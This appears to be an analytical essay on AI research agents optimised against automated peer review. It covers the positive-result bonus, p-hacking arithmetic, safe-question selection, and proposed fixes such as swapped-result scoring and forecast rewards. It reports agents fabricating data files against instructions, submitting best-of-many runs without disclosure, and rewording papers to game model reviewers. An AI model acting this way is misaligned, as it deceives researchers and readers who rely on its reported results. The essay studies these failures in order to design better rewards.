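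Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that human reviewers' errors partly cancel out because people have different expertise, while AI reviewers trained on similar data make the same errors. In their tests, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Their argument holds for the confirmation bonus, which a single model gives in full or not at all, but is weaker for the positive-result bonus, because the average human referee gives that too.

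### Twenty analyses of a treatment that does nothing

The orthopaedic referees scored identical methods 8.24 when the result was positive and 7.53 when it was null, a difference of 0.71. Suppose an AI system is rewarded with the methods score and studies a treatment that does nothing. An honest null result would score 7.53. If the system instead runs 20 independent analyses and reports any that is significant, it has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^20), so its expected score is 7.53 + 0.642 × 0.71, or 7.99.

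| Independent analyses | Chance of a false positive | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.57 |
| 5 | 23% | 7.69 |
| 20 | 64% | 7.99 |
| 60 | 95% | 8.21 |

The difference between 7.57 and 7.99 looks trivial, but to earn it the system produces nearly 13 times as many false positives.

Referees would also be unlikely to catch the system. The surgeons reported about 8% of the planted errors in the positive version and 17% in the null version. Suppose the extra analyses leave a flaw as visible as a planted error, and a referee who notices it takes off *D* points. The system still gains on average unless the expected deduction, 0.082 × *D*, is more than the 0.71-point gain. *D* would have to be more than 8.7 points, which is more than the paper's whole score. If referees read positive papers as critically as null ones, a deduction of 4.2 points would be enough to cancel the gain. Even 8%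 probably overstates the chance of detection, because a manuscript that contains only the chosen analysis has no visible flaw.

The example assumes that the 20 analyses are independent, but real analyses of the same data overlap, so 20 of them may give no more chances than five independent ones. The bonus comes from human referees' scores for one section of one invented trial, and a model reviewer's bonus may be larger or smaller. The example also assumes that extra analyses take almost no effort, which is true of software but not of a trial that needs new patients. Finally, it assumes that the reward does not depend on later events, such as a failed replication.

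### Reviews inside working systems

Sakana AI and academic collaborators built the AI Scientist, which generates ideas for machine-learning research, runs the experiments and writes the papers. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe an Automated Reviewer that writes five reviews of each paper and then decides whether to accept it. They used it to compare versions of the system. On papers from 2025, too recent to be in its training data, the reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier experiment.

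The Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers were equally accurate but tended to make opposite mistakes. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. The human reviewers accepted 17% of the rejected papers and rejected 52% of the accepted ones. A reward as lenient as the Automated Reviewer's gives a system little information about what separates a weak paper from an adequate one.

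Other systems revise a paper to raise its score. The one in *ScientistTwo* (2026) continues until a simulated reviewer gives the manuscript at least 8 or the budget runs out, and the one in *APRES* (2026) repeatedly revises whichever version has scored best. Stopping at a good score has the same flaw as stopping an experiment at a good p-value. Suppose a reviewer would give a paper 7.5 on average, and repeated reviews vary by half a point, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did. A single review would give the paper 8 or more 16% of the time, and at least one review in ten rounds would do so 82% of the time, even if the revisions changed nothing.

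In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a system revise rejected papers in response to an AI reviewer. A different AI reviewer also gave the later versions higher scores. This check is sensible, but weak if AI reviewers tend to score papers similarly. If scores are roughly normal and correlate as Baumann and colleagues found, the paper that one AI reviewer ranks first out of 100 would be at about the 89th percentile for another AI reviewer and the 65th for a human.

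In *LLM-REVal*'s simulation, revising rejected papers to suit AI reviews raised the scores of model-written papers by 0.30 points and those of human-written papers by 0.36. After two rounds of revision, the reviewers had accepted every model-written paper, but they never accepted some of the human-written ones.

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a system on review scores. It wrote three papers from each of several thousand reference lists, a model reviewer scored them, and the researchers trained the system to prefer the best of the three to the worst. Training raised the average score from 5.12 to 5.36. Keeping the best of 100 papers raised it to 7.02. Three human experts then each rated ten of the papers selected this way.

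| Papers | Model reviewer's score | Human reviewers' score |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, no selection | 5.36 | – |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| Preprints by people | 5.24 | – |
| All submissions to ICLR 2024 | – | 5.5 |
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |

The model reviewer scored the selected papers far above accepted ones, while people scored them below the average submission. Yet on ordinary papers it did about as well as individual experts, matching the conference's decisions 74% of the time against their 75%. It failed on papers that heavy selection had pushed to the top of its scale, which are the ones a developer would keep. The comparison is rough because the human scores came from different reviewers. The experts also did not rate any unselected papers, so selection may have improved the papers a little.

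### Safe questions

A system can honestly raise its share of positive results by testing hypotheses that are almost certainly true. With a power of 0.9 and the usual significance threshold of 0.05, 81.5% of studies will be significant if 90% of the hypotheses are true, and 13.5% if 10% are. The table also gives the expected score with the orthopaedic bonus, and how far the average study moves the beliefs of a reader whose prior matches the share of true hypotheses.

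| Prior | Significant results | Expected score | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81.5% | 8.11 | 0.153 |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 7.87 | 0.425 |
| 0.1 | 13.5% | 7.63 | 0.153 |

The change in belief is 2 × prior × (1 − prior) × (power − threshold), so readers learn as much from testing unlikely hypotheses as likely ones, and most from testing hypotheses that are as likely to be true as false. The reward, however, keeps rising with the prior. Switching from unlikely to likely hypotheses raises the reward by 0.48 points, slightly more than running 20 analyses on an ineffective treatment does.

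In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found a tendency of this kind in a version of The AI Scientist. They offered it 20 invented datasets and asked it to test its method on four. When the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, the easiest fifth of the datasets made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% without the scores. Another system, Agent Laboratory, mostly took the first four datasets on the list, which is careless but not biased towards easy datasets.

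In machine learning, a positive result usually means beating an existing method, so researchers can get one by comparing against a weak method, just as they can by testing a safe hypothesis. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations for fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

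The model reviewers that choose ideas may have the same effect. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Agon* that their reviewer preferred low-risk ideas with modest returns and discarded unlikely ones that might have had a large impact. The reviewer now rates an idea's chance of success and its impact separately, and a table gives the score for each combination. An unlikely idea with exceptional impact gets a 6, the same as a likely one with medium impact.

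### The best run and the best analysis

A rule for keeping the best result is enough to produce selective reporting. If a system trains the same model ten times and the outcomes vary only by luck, the best run will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called InnovationEval in which agents submitted the best of many near-identical runs for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice. Correcting for the selection removed most of the claimed improvement.

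Luo and colleagues looked for the cause inside the systems. They took five research attempts ranked from best to worst and reversed their test scores, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. Researchers are supposed to use test data only once, at the end. Both systems' internal reward favoured attempts with strong test scores even when the other scores were weak. A reward like this builds p-hacking into the system, whatever its language model would do on its own.

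The opportunities for p-hacking are also large. Researchers increasingly use language models to label texts, for example by political slant, and then test whether the labels differ between groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that when no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%, about the same as the chance of at least one false positive in 23 independent tests at the 0.05 level. McShane and colleagues found that language models treat 0.05 as a sharp divide, so a system scored by such models would gain most from getting p-values just below it.

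Luo and colleagues, however, found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately chose measures that flattered its results. Both did sometimes use part of a dataset, or make up a synthetic one, without saying so in the paper. Neither system was asked for a significant result, so these tests don't show how the systems would respond if a user demanded one or a reward depended on it.

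### Wording

Rewriting a paper costs much less than improving the research in it. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model 60 ICLR papers, each with an AI review, and asked it to rewrite them without running any new experiments. Averaged over the 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, scores rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at about 25 cents a paper. One of the four prompts told the rewriter to manipulate the reviewer, but scores rose with the others too.

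The rewritten papers contained more emphatic words, such as "robust", and more hedges, such as "may". In other experiments, reviewers marked hedging down, so confident wording can't be the whole explanation. Some rewrites added interpretations that the results didn't support. The papers also became more alike, as one would expect if the rewriter was moving them all towards the reviewers' taste.

In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, reviewers built on several companies' models gave a high score to a draft that people found absurd from its first sentence, which began "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted". Sun and colleagues call such a draft a "paper monster". After each round of revision, they have auditors check whether the text still reads like human scientific writing. The writer must fix any problems the auditors find before the next review. This stops the prose from drifting,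 but the claims in a fluent paper can still be exaggerated.

### Siding with the consensus

A system could earn the confirmation bonus by trying defensible analyses, like those the 71 teams that studied immigration chose among, until one gives the expected answer. It could also keep the result and change the explanation. According to Penn State, researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 write 380 papers about 95 patterns found in a search of financial data, with four different theoretical explanations for each pattern. An author can then submit the explanation the reviewer is most likely to believe.

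In Gao and Xiao's *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), 150 AI agents tested the same six hypotheses about stock-market data. Their answers differed widely because they chose different measures and methods. After the agents saw the top-rated papers, the spread of their estimates fell by 80–99% within the kinds of measure they converged on. Such agreement would make a literature look settled, although the agents had no new data and may just have copied the top-rated papers.

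Seeing a published answer can have a similar effect. In tests by Alizadeh et al., giving agents the original paper helped them slightly when they tried to reproduce its findings but biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible.

### Fabrication

Agents sometimes invent results when their work fails. In *PRBench* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing physics papers, some wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors and then made up data files, although the instructions forbade it. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes AI scientist systems that do the same and then report success.

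Agents may invent numbers less often than it appears. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 papers by agents passed an integrity check. They traced individual numbers back to the agents' files and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones were in those files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

Review scores probably did not teach these agents to invent data, but a reward that doesn't penalize invented data would make it more common. If each draft has a one in ten chance of containing an invented positive result, and the bonus for positive results lifts such drafts above otherwise equal ones, keeping the best of ten drafts will yield an invented result 65% of the time. Model reviewers do miss fabrication. They accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in the experiment behind *BadScientist* (2025), according to *Winning Reviews, Losing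 Discovery?* (2026), even though nobody had tuned the papers to please them. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity and still gave a passing score.

To save time in training CycleResearcher, Weng and colleagues had the system make up its experimental results, so the reward could depend only on how the results read. Human experts rated the soundness of its papers 2.6 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.2 for papers by The AI Scientist, which runs its experiments.

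### A literature that already leans positive

Research systems also learn from published papers, and Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that they will amplify the literature's preference for positive results. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in the abstract.

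Chauhan defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, the estimate is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The gap could widen in three steps. A search for papers on a hypothesis finds mostly supporting ones, a language model then summarises mixed evidence as if it were consistent, and an automated reviewer favours the confident version. Chauhan gives these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to 2.18.

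Nobody has measured those multipliers. Chauhan chose them as cautious guesses from research on related problems, such as how often models overstate findings in summaries, and calls them first-order estimates. Lower guesses still give 1.52 or 1.33, but the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the calculation could never show a system narrowing the gap. The result is also hard to interpret. It is 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22, which is too large to be a difference between two shares, and Chauhan describes it as an index.

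Researchers could measure the first two multipliers by building a collection of studies in which 44% of the results are positive, as in psychology's registered reports, and counting the positive share of what a system retrieves and then of what it writes. A retrieval multiplier of 1.4 would mean that about 62% of the retrieved studies were positive. A multiplier could also be below 1, since the leading models' predictions about new hypotheses in the biology test were too pessimistic, even though the models were trained on the same literature.

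Chauhan's argument is more persuasive about repetition. If later systems read papers written by earlier ones, a small bias could compound. A person who revives a discredited idea wastes one project, but a system can revive it thousands of times before anyone publishes a correction.

### Reasons the danger may be small

The bonuses in the human experiments were modest, around 0.4 standard deviations. A system with obvious faults, such as code that doesn't run, would gain more by fixing them than by chasing significant results, so early in training the scores might mostly improve its research. But training favours whatever scores higher, even if only slightly, and once the system has fixed the obvious faults, the bonus will make up a larger share of its remaining possible gains.

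Review scores also track quality to some extent. Human experts gave CycleResearcher's papers 4.8 and The AI Scientist's 3.6, so a system that did well with a model reviewer also did better with experts, though not nearly as well as the model reviewer's scores suggested.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which researchers read every model call and all the code that agents produced in two projects. They found no significant reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is measured), and the agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. However, both of the agents' papers would have been desk-rejected for exceeding the page limit, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the researchers who had originally worked on the same questions also rejected them. Training on those verdicts would have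 discouraged everything about the papers, including their honest reporting of negative results.

Reviewers don't always prefer positive results. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop, and the one that scored well enough for acceptance reported a negative result. The workshop was about failed ideas, so its reviewers were looking for such papers. A developer could train a system on scores from reviewers like these, but the system might then learn to produce negative results instead of positive ones.

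People will check important papers before relying on them, which should catch some errors, but few if they check only the paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model audit AI-written research for the faults they were studying. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the system's logs and code.

### Scoring the plan

Reviewers of registered reports score the question and methods before any results exist, so their scores can't depend on the results. CycleResearcher's developers, who wanted to avoid running experiments during training, could have taken the same approach and rewarded the idea and design without asking for results.

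Reviewers may still prefer plans whose hypotheses they find plausible, so the system would still have a reason to choose safe questions. An AI system can also run a computer experiment in minutes and then present the analysis that worked as if it had been planned in advance. Human authors could cheat in the same way, but doing so is much easier for a system that runs hundreds of experiments a day. Developers would have to withhold the data until the reviewer has scored the plan, or check the logs for earlier runs.

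### Paying for accurate forecasts

A developer could have the system state the probability that its finding will replicate, and reward it with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which gives the highest expected reward to honest forecasts. The system would then have little reason to p-hack. If a false positive has a 5% chance of replicating, forecasting 95% gives an expected penalty of 0.86, while forecasting 5% gives 0.05.

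The simple version of this reward has a flaw, because an honest forecaster's expected penalty is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the true probability. The penalty is 0.25 when *q* is 0.5 but only 0.09 when it is 0.9, so a system that picks its own questions would again pick safe ones. Developers can fix this by paying for improvement over someone else's forecast. If a panel of experts says *r*, an honest system can expect to beat them by

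(*r* − *q*)²

The system earns nothing for a question on which everyone already knows the answer. If the experts say 0.9 and the true figure is 0.5, it earns 0.16. It would therefore look for questions on which experts are wrong, which is better than looking for positive results. The drawback is the cost of running enough replications to settle the forecasts.

### Rerunning the work

Rerunning the code exposes invented and misplaced numbers. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild the analyses of 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. With the best three agents, the estimates matched the sign of the originals over 85% of the time. That isn't reliable enough for automatic penalties, so a person should look more closely at any mismatch. If a sound paper has ten main estimates, each with an independent 15% chance of a mismatch, four in five such papers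 would have at least one.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces each number in a paper to the run that produced it. Human judges agreed with 92% of its certifications, but it certified only 23% of the numbers, and most of the others were fine too. Developers could therefore reward certified numbers without penalizing the rest. A system that tried to exploit this reward would learn to label its numbers clearly, which does no harm.

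Neither check catches p-hacking, because a p-hacked analysis gives the same answer every time it is run. To catch it, the developer would also have to run the analyses that the system left out. For a useless treatment, about one in 20 analyses would be significant, and if the reward were based on that share, the system would gain nothing by reporting the significant one.

### Swapping the result

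Luo and colleagues' reversed test scores suggest an easy way to check a reward before using it. The developer makes a copy of each paper with the opposite result, sends both versions to the reviewer and compares the scores. The average gap estimates the bonus, which the developer could subtract from later scores. The estimate will go out of date as the system's papers change, so the developer would have to repeat the test during training.

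A better reward is the average score of the two versions. One version always has the positive result and the other the null one, so every paper gets *a*/2 whatever the study found. If the two results support opposite views, every paper also gets *b*/2, because each reviewer agrees with exactly one of them. Both bonuses are then constant, so the system can't raise its reward by choosing safe questions, searching for significant results or inventing a result.

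This doubles the number of reviews, and someone has to make the swapped version consistent throughout, including its tables and discussion. It also removes credit for results that deserve it, such as a discovery that overturns a common treatment, so a person would have to judge the value of the finding separately. It does nothing about overstated wording, because a system that overstates its claims would do so in both versions.
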